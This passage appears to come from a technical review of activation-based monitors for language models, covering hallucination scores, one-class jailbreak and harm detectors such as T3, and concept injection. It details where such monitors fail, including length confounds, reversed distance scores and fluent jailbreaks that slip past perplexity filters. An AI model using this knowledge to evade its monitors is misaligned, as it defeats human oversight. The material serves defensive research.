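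### Very long activations in ordinary text

Language models pose a further problem because some of their activations are enormous in normal operation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations in LLaMA2-7B reach values in the thousands, while the median size is about 0.2. These activations appear at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break, always in the same two dimensions of the vector. Their values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 long passages, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

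The model depends on these entries but doesn't use them to store information about the input. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead fixed the same entries at their average values, accuracy stayed at 69%.

This makes averaging norms across tokens misleading. An activation with 4,096 entries of size 0.2 has a norm of about 13. If the first token has a norm of 2,557 and every other token has a norm of 13, the average is 267 for a ten-token prompt and 38 for a 100-token prompt. The short prompt looks seven times more extreme only because it is short. Leaving out the first token would fix this in LLaMA2-13B, where the large values occur only at that token, but not in Mixtral-8x7B, where they also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

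Massive activations can even break the norm calculation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma-3's values exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold, and became infinities. A monitor using this format would compute an infinite norm for an ordinary request.

Nonsense produces the same large values as meaningful text. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens. In one sequence, the first token, the Czech word "stejně", developed a massive activation, while the other four did not. They traced this to one entry in the input to an early layer's feed-forward block, a part of the network that processes each token separately. That entry was 8.8 for the first token, and every other entry was below 2 in size. When such an entry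 *x* is large, the block's output is approximately *x*² times a fixed vector with a few very large entries. They also fed the block random numbers. Moving the largest number into that entry's position produced massive activations, but moving it into either of two other positions did not.

The norm of the first token mostly reflects its position, so it is unlikely to separate random typing from a polite email.

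### Short vectors for rare tokens

An unusually short vector at the start of the computation can reveal unfamiliar input. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for "glitch tokens", which are in a model's vocabulary but were rare or absent in its training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Such tokens can make a model produce garbled or invented output, and attackers may be able to exploit them.

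Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with a stored vector called an embedding. In many models, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token occurs, although weight decay may also shrink all the weights slightly at each step. The embedding of a token that never occurs therefore stays short or shrinks towards zero.

Land and Bartolo tested the whole vocabulary of the open model OLMo v1.7 7B with prompts that should make a model repeat a given token. The model gave the right token a probability below 1% for 191 of 49,575 tokens. The 2% of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings included 175 of these 191, or 92%. But 818 of the 993 tokens in that 2% passed the test, so a short embedding alone is weak evidence of a problem.

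The length of a token's embedding is fixed by the stored weights, so it is the same in an attack as in an innocent question. A monitor could use a list of rare tokens instead of calculating this length. The list would help with some garbled strings, but it would miss new ideas expressed in common words and familiar tokens in a meaningless order.

No study seems to compare activation norms (vector lengths) for attacks, nonsense, novelty and confabulation in one language model. The nearest evidence on wrong answers comes from *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026). The paper compared the vectors that Llama 3.2 3B's attention mechanism, which passes information between tokens, produced for true and false answers. On two question sets, the vectors' lengths differed most in the middle layers, but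 the pattern did not hold in every layer. The result doesn't show whether an attack or an unfamiliar question would change the lengths in the same way.

### Scores for a whole text

Some scores use the activations of all *m* tokens in a text at one layer. They start from a table *G* whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product *h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ, where *h*ᵢ is the activation of token *i*. The eigenvalues of *G*, *λ*₁ to *λ*_m, measure how much of the activations' total squared length lies along each of their main directions. If the activations all point the same way, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are near zero.

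The hidden score, which Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *LLM-Check*, is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues:

HS = (1/*m*) Σᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ.

It measures the volume that the activations span. Matrix entropy instead measures how evenly they spread across directions:

ME = −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ / Σⱼ *λ*ⱼ.

A text with only two tokens shows the difference:

| Two activations | Eigenvalues | Hidden score | Matrix entropy |
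|---|---|---|---|
| Length 10, at right angles | 100, 100 | 4.61 | 0.69 |
| Length 10, 26° apart | 190, 10 | 3.77 | 0.20 |
| Length 20, 26° apart | 760, 40 | 5.16 | 0.20 |

The hidden score falls when the vectors move closer together, but doubling their length raises it by more than it fell. The score therefore depends on both size and shape, while matrix entropy depends only on shape. A single massive activation can distort matrix entropy too. If one token's vector is 200 times longer than the others, nearly all the squared length lies along its direction and the entropy is close to zero, whatever the rest of the text contains.

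The attention score, also from *LLM-Check*, uses the weights with which each token draws on itself and the tokens before it. These weights add up to 1. With *A*ⱼⱼ as the weight that token *j* gives to itself, the score for a layer with *n* attention heads (parallel sets of weights) is

AS = (1/*mn*) Σ_heads Σⱼ ln *A*ⱼⱼ.

A token that gives itself an attention weight of 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the score, and one that gives itself 0.05 contributes −3.00, so a higher score means that tokens attend more to themselves. The score also depends on length. If every token spread its attention evenly, the score would be −1.51 for ten tokens and −3.64 for 100.

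Researchers disagree about whether high or low scores are suspicious. In the experiments below, false answers tended to have higher attention scores. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats strong self-attention as a sign of coherent reasoning and weak self-attention as a possible sign of hallucination. Binkowski and colleagues link hallucinations to attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first one, that attract much of the attention despite carrying little meaning. A token that attends strongly to a sink has less attention left for itself, so their account also fits low scores better than high ones.

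### Five faults in templated answers

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested what changes these three scores. They wrote 550 correct question-and-answer pairs in three domains: 400 multiplications of numbers from 40 to 59, 70 dates of historical events, and 80 questions about how often a word appears in a list. Every response followed the same template, repeating the question before giving a number. They then introduced five kinds of fault at up to three levels of severity.

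Yeats and colleagues fed these answers to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not written any of them, and recorded its activations and attention weights at all 32 layers. They assumed that the model would process a supplied error much as it would process its own. The table gives AUROCs for the most severe level of each fault, with the three domains mixed in roughly equal numbers.

| Fault | How the researchers made it | Hidden score | Attention score | Matrix entropy |
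|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | The response answers a question from another domain | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Incoherence | The response gives wrong answers, then the right one | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Incompleteness | The response stops after 70% of its length | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Under-confidence | The word "not" precedes the answer | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Factual error | The number is far from the right one | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

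The hidden score's AUROC of 0.03 for incoherence means that incoherent answers almost always score lower than correct ones. If an alarm set on high values flagged 5% of correct answers, it could catch at most about 3% of the incoherent ones. To catch half of the incoherent answers, it would have to flag at least 94% of the correct ones.

Flagging low scores instead of high ones would detect incoherence almost perfectly but miss most irrelevant and incomplete answers. Flagging both could catch all three, but the operator would have to check whether the score was high or low, and a high score could still mean either irrelevance or incompleteness.

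Text length may explain much of the pattern. The most incoherent responses stated an answer four times, so they were much longer than the correct ones, while the incomplete responses were shorter. Longer text tends to lower the attention score, and repetitive longer text should also lower the hidden score, because repeated words have similar activations and add little volume. Matrix entropy can rise with length, since its maximum is ln *m*. Counting tokens might therefore separate these two faults from correct answers as well as these scores do, but Yeats and colleagues don't report that comparison.

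The template may also partly explain the results for irrelevance. A correct response repeated the user's question word for word, whereas an irrelevant one repeated a different question, which would make the activations more varied and raise the hidden score. Real answers seldom copy the question in full, so this difference might be much smaller in ordinary conversation. The under-confidence result is also hard to interpret, because putting "not" before a correct answer makes the statement false rather than doubtful.

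The factual errors are the closest to invented answers, and the scores detected them little better than chance. The scores worked better within some individual domains. For the largest multiplication errors, the hidden score and matrix entropy both reached 0.92. The attention score did best on historical dates, at 0.75, and on counting, at 0.65. Mixing the domains lowered performance because a change of subject moved the scores more than a wrong answer did. A monitor calibrated on multiplication could therefore mistake a correct answer about history for an error, or the reverse, which is a problem if it is meant to tell novelty from confabulation.

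Yeats and colleagues report each AUROC for the layer that gave the highest value. An operator who had to choose one layer in advance would usually do worse. For the attention score with mixed domains, irrelevance was easiest to detect at layer 5, incompleteness at layer 17 and factual errors at layer 30. This selection makes the results for incoherence more damaging, because the hidden score's AUROC was no higher than 0.03 at any layer.

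### Comparing an answer with altered copies

To remove the effect of the subject, Yeats and colleagues compared each answer with versions of itself. They made six copies of a response and changed its number by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5. They then computed

*f*\* = (*f* − *μ*) / *s*,

where *f* is the score of the original response, *μ* the average score of the copies and *s* their standard deviation. If the model can recognize the right answer, the score should be low for the original when it is correct, and unremarkable when it is wrong.

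In a talk on the paper, Yeats and colleagues use 4 × 3 as an example. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose the response "12" has a hidden score of 3.0, and its six altered copies score 3.2, 3.2, 3.3, 3.3, 3.4 and 3.4. The copies' average is 3.3 and their standard deviation is 0.08, so *f*\* is about −3.7. Now suppose the response is "11", with a score of 3.3. One of its copies is the correct "12", which scores 3.0, and the others score 3.2, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 and 3.4, so *f*\* is about 0.4. A history answer might have a hidden score of 8 instead of 3, but the difference would no longer matter, because its copies would also score about 8.

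With the domains mixed, this raised the AUROC for the smallest factual errors by 34 to 40 points. The hidden score and matrix entropy both reached 0.96, and the attention score reached 0.89. But the test suited the method, because a small error was often 1, 2 or 5 away from the truth, so one of the altered copies was often correct. In the counting domain, the smallest errors were always off by one, so one copy was always correct. This can't fully explain the gains, because the adjusted hidden score also separated larger errors well in the later layers, including many for which no copy was correct.

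The monitor would have to find the part of the response that states the answer, perhaps with a second language model, and generate alternatives that suit the question. Changing a date by a few days is easy, but it is less clear what to substitute for a person's occupation or a step in an argument. With six copies, each answer requires seven passes through the model instead of one. The method also needs an answer to alter, so it doesn't obviously apply to random typing or to a jailbreak that asks for an essay.

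The study tested one model on short synthetic texts, with no attacks or meaningless prompts. But it shows that three scores from the same computation can respond in opposite ways to the same fault.

### A score tested on natural answers

Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, propose a related statistic and test it on more realistic text. They arrange the activations in a matrix and compute its singular values *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ …, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues above. The D-Score is the number of singular values that are close enough to the largest:

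D = number of *i* with *σ*₁/*σ*ᵢ ≤ *τ*.

If the singular values are 100, 40, 15 and 3 and *τ* is 10, the D-Score is 3. Doubling every activation leaves it unchanged. The reasoning behind the score is that a false statement may activate both the statement and some trace of learned information that contradicts it, which would add directions.

The tests used FAVA-Annotation, in which people marked several kinds of error in language models' writing, and summaries from RAGTruth, in which people marked claims that the source document doesn't support. Unlike Yeats and colleagues' templates, both contain errors that models actually made.

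| Model | FAVA: hidden score | FAVA: D-Score | RAGTruth: hidden score | RAGTruth: D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.541 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.615 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.582 | 0.639 | 0.519 | 0.602 |

The D-Score had the higher AUROC in all six comparisons, but its advantage is less clear at a usable threshold. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, it detected between 12% and 18% of the faulty texts, and for Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth the hidden score detected more (16% against 13%).

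Raimondi and colleagues expect the D-Score to work only when the model has some internal sign that a claim is wrong. To check this, they asked each model whether the FAVA texts contained a hallucination and dropped the faulty texts that it failed to recognize. The D-Score's AUROC for Llama-3-8B rose to 0.725. This fits their explanation, but the dropped texts contained errors that an operator would need the monitor to catch.

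They acknowledge that a long or complex text could raise the score even if it contains no errors, and that they chose the best layer after seeing the results. Massive activations could also cause a problem. If the first token's vector is far longer than the others, *σ*₁ is close to that vector's length, and the D-Score then compares the rest of the text with a nearly constant number that has little to do with the text's meaning.

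Signals from inside a model may also duplicate information in its output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the information available from the output into one detector. Adding hidden activations raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. A hidden-state score may therefore add little to an entropy monitor, even if it has a good AUROC on its own.

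### Errors that may leave no trace

Some factual errors may have no distinctive geometry. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues this for wrong answers that keep the vocabulary and form of the right one. For example, "Sydney" is a wrong answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", but it names an Australian city and fills the same grammatical role as "Canberra". Marín distinguishes such errors from answers that ignore a supplied document and from answers that drift into foreign material. Marín calls the last group "confabulation", whether or not the answer changes between samples.

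The main test used 817 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA. A score that compared the direction from question to answer with the usual direction for true answers had an AUROC of 0.535, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Simple similarity between question and answer did worse, at 0.365, because the false answers were closer to the questions. A classifier trained on labelled answers reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, since the true answers are longer and more hedged.

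Marín also found that tests with artificial errors can make a detector look more accurate than it is. One person without expert knowledge wrote 212 wrong answers from memory, and each was paired with a correct answer. Using similarity to the question to choose between them identified the correct answer in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model that compared the texts. The same method succeeded in 88% to 97% of pairs on HaluEval, where ChatGPT had been instructed to write the false answers. The sample is small and reflects one person's mistakes, but the difference is a reason to doubt that near-perfect results on templated faults would carry over to ordinary use.

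Marín's claim about undetectable errors is based on vectors from sentence encoders, not on the activations of the model that answers the question. Sentence encoders are separate models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, whether or not the texts are true. Yeats and colleagues' altered copies also kept all the original wording except a number, yet Llama's activations often distinguished the right number from nearby ones. An error that can't be detected in a sentence encoder's vectors may therefore still be detectable in the activations of a model that has learned the answer.

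The birthday of an obscure researcher is a harder case than 4 × 3. If the model never learned the date, nothing inside it should distinguish the true date from nearby dates. The comparison with altered copies might flag a made-up date because it doesn't stand out from its neighbours, but it would flag the true date for the same reason.

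## Distance from normal activations

Unlike size and shape scores, which describe one text at a time, a distance score compares each text with a collection of normal ones. The operator therefore decides what counts as normal by choosing the collection.

### Fitting a detector to normal examples

A one-class detector works in four steps:

1. The operator collects examples of normal use, such as past questions to a customer-service chatbot.
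2. A model turns each example into a single vector. Language models produce one activation per token, so the detector averages them or keeps only the last. Some detectors use a separate sentence encoder instead.
3. The detector computes the average *μ* of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ.
4. For each new input, it computes the Mahalanobis distance from *μ* and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

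The third step needs either many examples or short vectors. Two hundred examples can vary in at most 199 directions, so if the vectors have 1,000 entries, Σ has no inverse and the distance is undefined. Saghir avoids this by reducing each text to nine numbers and adding 0.001 to the diagonal of Σ.

A one-class detector isn't tied to known attack methods, which is useful because attackers keep inventing new ones. It learns from normal examples, which are the kind an operator is most likely to have.

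### One kind of score, three purposes

Researchers have proposed distance scores for detecting novelty, invented answers and harmful requests.

Hofmann and colleagues address novelty with AP-OOD, a method that corrects a weakness in averaging a text's token activations. Suppose a normal text has two tokens with activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has two with (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both texts average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. AP-OOD learns from normal texts which tokens to weight heavily, and measures distance along several learned directions.

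One test compared AP-OOD with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on a model trained to summarize BBC news articles, with the threshold set so that 95% of normal articles passed. The Mahalanobis distance let through 92% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, while AP-OOD let through 13%. Reddit posts were easier to detect, with 2.4% passing under the Mahalanobis distance and none under AP-OOD. Detection was much harder in translation, where AP-OOD missed an average of at least 70% of texts across eight unfamiliar collections.

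Novelty can matter even when the input is harmless. Hofmann and colleagues mention a summarizer trained on BBC articles that often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". But they treat sorting flagged inputs by kind as a separate, later task.

Liu and colleagues apply the same family of methods to invented answers. They treat each step of writing as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible class. One of their scores, fDBD, measures how far the last activation *z* would have to move before the model preferred a different token. For the preferred token *a* and an alternative *b*, the distance is approximately

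*D* = |*s*_a − *s*_b| / ‖*w*_a − *w*_b‖,

where *s* is a token's score before the softmax and *w* is the vector of weights that produces it. If the two scores are 5 and 3 and the weight vectors are 4 apart, *D* is 0.5. The detector divides this by the activation's distance from a central point, then averages over alternatives and over the tokens of the answer. Here a small distance is the suspicious one, because it means that the model nearly chose something else.

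The central point should be the average activation over the training data, but that is hard to compute for a large language model, so Liu and colleagues use the point at which the model is least able to choose between tokens. Their score therefore needs no reference set and is closer to the uncertainty scores than to the Mahalanobis distance. On three sets of reasoning questions, fDBD and a related score reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78, usually a few points above the alternatives. Their advantage can shrink on trivia questions with answers of only a few tokens, such as the obscure researcher's birthday.

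A harm detection study that tried to build a safety monitor from normal examples alone also used fDBD as a baseline. The fDBD score's AUROC ranged from 0.29 for harmful coding requests to 0.85 for a set of malicious instructions.

### Trust the Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, start from the premise that adversarial prompts "must deviate from natural language patterns to exploit model vulnerabilities". If so, a detector built on safe prompts can catch new kinds of attack. Fluent jailbreaks are a problem for this premise if it refers to wording, since perplexity filters miss them. Ganguly and colleagues instead look for the deviation in meaning, and their detector, T3, passes each prompt through three sentence encoders.

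T3 compares a prompt with its neighbours instead of measuring a single distance from a centre. Around each reference prompt, it draws a ball just large enough to reach that prompt's *k* nearest neighbours in the reference set, then checks whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, large enough to reach its *k* nearest neighbours among the other prompts being tested, and checks whether any reference prompts fall inside, and how many. These four features from three encoders give 12 numbers per prompt. A density model or a one-class boundary, fitted to the same numbers for safe prompts, turns them into an anomaly score.

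Two of the four features therefore depend on which other prompts are in the test. Suppose the reference prompts lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, *k* is 1, and the new prompt lies at 9. If the nearest other test prompt is at 9.5, the new prompt's ball has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference prompts. If the nearest other test prompt is instead at 0.5, the same prompt's ball has a radius of 8.5 and contains all three.

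On four benchmarks, T3's reported error rate was between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four features, but between 21% and 35% with only the two that don't depend on other test prompts. A chatbot's traffic is a changing mixture of requests, so the accuracy of the four-feature version could change with it. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into software that serves language models, where it checked answers in batches of 32 as the model wrote them. This slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%, but the test measured speed and doesn't show how well T3 detects harm in mixed traffic.

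### The headline results

The reference set for most tests had about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations. Ganguly and colleagues report results on 18 benchmarks, with up to 40 times fewer false alarms than specialized safety models. About 1,000 safe examples were enough for an AUROC of roughly 0.90.

The paper defines its error rates as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones, but the reported rates appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when 95% of safe ones pass. One test used 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones, and its reported rate of 22.17% matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. Another test used 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, and its rate of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46. The mix-up does not affect AUROC.

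T3 did well on toxic comments and hate speech, with AUROCs between 0.963 and 0.994 on six benchmarks for the better of its two versions. On the OffensEval benchmark, its reported error was 2.0%, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a trained safety classifier. Ganguly and colleagues call DuoGuard the best baseline there, but their table gives 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer. Perspective API slightly outperformed T3 on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. T3 outperformed the baselines on most of these benchmarks, but by less than the comparison with DuoGuard suggests.

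The results for harmful requests and attacks are more mixed:

| Benchmark | T3, better version | Best trained or commercial safety model |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Measured by AUROC, T3 was ahead on two sets and behind on four. That is still impressive for a detector trained on no harmful examples, particularly since the ordinary Mahalanobis distance ranked examples backward on five of the six sets, with AUROCs of 0.22 to 0.41. T3 also reached 0.98 on 46 jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests as a student's questions, though the researchers fitted it to a different reference set for that test.

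T3 reached 0.996 on harmful requests about code and 0.998 on those about human resources. Across 14 languages, its better version scored between 0.977 and 0.982. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content leaves a "language-agnostic geometric signature".

### What the detector was compared with

In most of these tests, the safe prompts came from the same collections as the reference set, while the harmful texts came from elsewhere. For example, T3 had to separate held-out instructions from hateful tweets. A harmless tweet also differs from an instruction to a chatbot, and these tests don't show whether T3 would flag it too. This difference in form may explain why T3 did so well on tweets and comments but less well on harmful requests, which have the same form as the safe prompts.

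The tests on code and languages have the same gap. All the code prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged every question about code would have scored just as well. The language tests included harmful prompts in each language but no separate group of harmless ones. Detection was about as good in English as in the other languages, so an unfamiliar language can't be the whole explanation. But the result doesn't show that T3 would accept a harmless question in Faroese.

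WildGuardMix contains both harmful and harmless prompts, but Ganguly and colleagues used only those labelled harmful or adversarial and again drew the safe half of the test from their own collections. T3 had the highest AUROC of the methods compared, 0.89, but flagging a harmless prompt written in an adversarial style counted as a correct detection.

The over-refusal test comes closer. OR-Bench contains safe prompts that models tend to refuse, along with toxic prompts that they should refuse. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.934 on it, slightly above DuoGuard's 0.931, but the researchers had first refitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts and then tested it on another 1,500. The test therefore shows that T3 can learn to treat difficult but safe prompts as normal when given thousands of examples. How a detector fitted to ordinary instructions would score such prompts without those examples,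 which is the usual situation with novelty, remains untested here.

T3 and every other method performed at about chance on the texts where safe and harmful examples were most alike, a set of paired responses in which people had preferred one to the other. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the supposedly safe responses, many of which contained profanity, and conclude that T3 depends on a carefully chosen reference set. However, the paper's appendix lists the same collection as one of the four sources of the main reference set.

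With mathematics problems as the reference set, nearly all the methods tested in the paper detected questions about philosophy, literature and cooking almost perfectly. This is useful for keeping a mathematics tutor on topic, but a question about cooking can trigger the same signal as an attack. The paper's definition of harmful input includes "off-topic queries".

### An angle instead of a distance

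Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, uses an even simpler detector with only 200 safe prompts. It finds the direction *c* along which their last-token activations vary most, then measures the angle between that direction and the activation *h* of a new prompt:

*θ* = arccos(*h* · *c* / ‖*h*‖), with *c* of length 1.

The anomaly score rises as the angle *θ* gets further from its average for safe prompts, in either direction. Using the angle removes the influence of the activation's length, which grows from layer to layer.

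Llorente-Saguer tested two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, each in three versions, including one altered so that it could no longer refuse. The detector separated 520 harmful prompts from 520 ordinary ones with AUROCs between 0.937 and 0.964. Removing a model's ability to refuse made almost no difference. The detector also separated harmful prompts from the safe but aggressive-sounding ones in XSTest, such as an innocent question that uses the word "kill", with an AUROC of 1.000 for every version.

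In the chat version of Qwen3.5, safe prompts had an average angle of 1.18 radians and harmful ones 1.80. The order was reversed in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, where safe prompts averaged 1.76 and harmful ones 1.32. The two-sided score was essential because a detector that flagged only large angles would have tended to flag safe prompts instead of harmful ones on Qwen2.5.

The angles of the harmful prompts also varied much less than those of the safe prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians compared with about 0.2 to 0.3. Llorente-Saguer suspects this is due to the wording of AdvBench, the source of all the harmful prompts, where many prompts follow the same template. Since the detector reads only the last token, even a difference in final punctuation might help it separate the two groups. Llorente-Saguer also chose the best layer using the harmful test prompts,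 although performance varied by less than 0.08 across layers.

The later paper *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that, across 12 models, the direction separating harmful from benign prompts was on average 82° away from the direction in which benign prompts vary most. Because the two directions are nearly perpendicular, much of the success of measuring angles from the second may come from something other than harm. An angular method it tested caught 60.7% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than a direction optimized for the task.

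### The effect of text length

Saghir tested whether distance scores still work when both groups come from the same collection and have similar lengths. One score was adapted from D²HScore, a hallucination detector based on how activations spread out and drift between layers. Saghir's own score is the Mahalanobis distance over nine features that describe how activations change direction from layer to layer, how much they differ between tokens, and how the attention and feed-forward outputs compare.

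To match lengths, Saghir binned texts by token count and kept equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each bin. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen3-0.6B on the data used to develop the features.

| Texts to detect | D²HScore adaptation, all texts | D²HScore adaptation, matched | Saghir's distance, all texts | Saghir's distance, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
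| Jailbreaks | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| Toxic chats | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Hate speech | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 |

After matching by length, the D²HScore adaptation went from excellent to almost useless on spam, which suggests that it had mostly been detecting differences in length. Saghir's distance improved slightly on spam and clearly on jailbreaks. However, only 30% of the spam examples remained for Saghir's distance after matching, so its matched spam result applies only to the lengths that spam and normal messages share.

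### Useful features, backward distances

In the last two rows, Saghir's distance has another problem that matching doesn't solve. It rated hateful tweets as more normal than ordinary ones, even though its features could help tell them apart. On held-out tweets of matched length, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644, while the distance computed from the same nine features reached 0.444. For toxic chats, the figures were 0.656 and 0.457.

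A simple identity helps to explain this. In one dimension, let *μ* be the centre of the reference set, *ν* the centre of the group being scored, and *z* a member of that group. Then

(*z* − *μ*)² = (*ν* − *μ*)² + 2(*z* − *ν*)(*ν* − *μ*) + (*z* − *ν*)².

Averaged over the group, the middle term vanishes because *z* − *ν* averages to zero. What remains is

mean squared distance = (*ν* − *μ*)² + variance of the group.

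The first term measures how far the group's centre has moved, and the second measures how spread out its members are. With many features, they become (*ν* − *μ*)ᵀ*P*(*ν* − *μ*) and tr(*PC*), where *P* is the inverse of the reference covariance (with Saghir's small correction), *C* is the group's own covariance, and tr sums the diagonal entries.

Suppose normal texts are centred on the reference and have a variance of 9, so their mean squared distance from it is 9. Anomalous texts have a centre whose squared distance from the reference is 2 and a variance of 5, so their mean squared distance is 2 + 5 = 7. The anomalous texts are therefore closer to the reference on average, even though their centre is farther away. If both groups follow bell curves, distance gives an AUROC of about 0.47. A linear classifier trained on labels could instead rank the same points by their position along the line,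 which gives 0.65.

Saghir found this pattern in the real data. For held-out hate speech, the centre term was 0.38 higher than for normal tweets, but the spread term was 2.08 lower. For spam, the centre term was 5.09 higher and the spread term was 4.33 higher, and distance separated spam from normal tweets well.

To test the role of spread, Saghir moved the anomalous points towards or away from their own centre until they were as spread out as the normal points. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic chats. For spam it fell from 0.742 to 0.636, because the spam's wider spread had been helping detection. An operator couldn't use this adjustment to improve detection, since it requires knowing which texts are anomalous. A larger average distance also doesn't guarantee an AUROC above 0.5, because AUROC compares individual texts. On Civil Comments,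 equalizing the spread made the toxic comments' mean squared distance larger than that of the normal ones, but the AUROC was still only 0.488.

Reversing the score isn't a general solution either, since it would help with hate speech but ruin the detection of spam.

### Where the reversal did and did not recur

The reversal appeared again in two tests whose method Saghir had fixed in advance. The AUROC was 0.467 for toxic comments in Civil Comments and 0.435 for ironic tweets. Irony isn't harmful, so the cause of the reversal is not specific to toxic language.

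In all five models tested, which had between 360 million and 4 billion parameters, hate speech ranked as less anomalous than the comparison texts. Toxic chats did too in four of the models, and ranked at chance in the fifth. Jailbreaks and spam ranked as more anomalous in all five. On held-out data, the AUROC was 0.657 for jailbreaks and 0.742 for spam, but the jailbreak result rested on only 18 matched texts per group and could have been chance.

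Distance showed no further clear reversals on ten earlier datasets. It was better than chance on five, including prompt injections (0.711), JailbreakBench (0.623) and two sets of unfamiliar topics (0.687 and 0.792), and inconclusive on the other five. Distance can do worse than chance, but the results don't show that it usually does. They also come from small models and one set of features, so they provide little direct evidence about the sentence encoders in T3.

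### What could reconcile the results

Llorente-Saguer's harmful prompts were even more tightly clustered than Saghir's hateful tweets, but distance still separated them from safe prompts. By the same identity, a group's mean squared distance from the safe centre is the squared shift of its own centre plus its variance. In units of the safe prompts' variance, the safe group scores 0 + 1. In the chat version of Qwen3.5, the harmful group scores about 5.4 + 0.01, because its centre lies 2.3 standard deviations away. A large enough shift in the centre outweighs any loss of spread. It is unclear whether harmful intent or the template caused the shift.

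The studies' results differ most on Civil Comments, where T3 detected toxic comments with an AUROC of 0.968 and Saghir's distance scored 0.467, slightly worse than chance. T3 used instructions to a chatbot as its "normal" group, while Saghir used non-toxic comments from the same collection. The choice of detector also contributed to the gap. In Ganguly and colleagues' own tests, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.623 on Civil Comments, even with the easier comparison against chatbot instructions.

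Researchers could separate these explanations by fitting T3 to non-toxic comments, then testing it on new toxic and non-toxic comments of matched length, scoring each one without reference to the rest of the test set. If the AUROC stayed near 0.97, T3's neighbour-based features would be detecting something about toxicity that Saghir's distance misses. If it fell towards 0.5, most of the original result would come from the difference between comments and instructions.

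Another test could run the original T3, which was fitted to instructions, on harmless tweets, ordinary coding questions, requests in Faroese and random typing. This may be the more important test for an operator. If T3 scored all of these as high as hate speech, it would be a good novelty detector, but its alarms would not be evidence of harm.

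## What a model can report about its own anomalies

A distance score reduces thousands of activation values to one number, but the model uses all of them to write its next token. An operator could also ask a chatbot whether anything about its current state is unusual, and if so, what.

A model's report about its own anomalies is hard to check. Training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can produce a plausible description whatever its activations contain. Normally nobody knows what the right description would be.

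### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gets around this by adding a known concept to the activations and then asking the model about it. The procedure, called concept injection, has four steps:

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activation at one layer, just before the reply. Subtracting the average activation for the same prompt with other words leaves a vector *v* that represents bread.
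2. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that "thoughts" can be injected into the model, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On injection trials, the researcher replaces each activation *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength, from just before the question to the end of the answer. On control trials, the activations stay as they are.
4. Another language model grades the answers.

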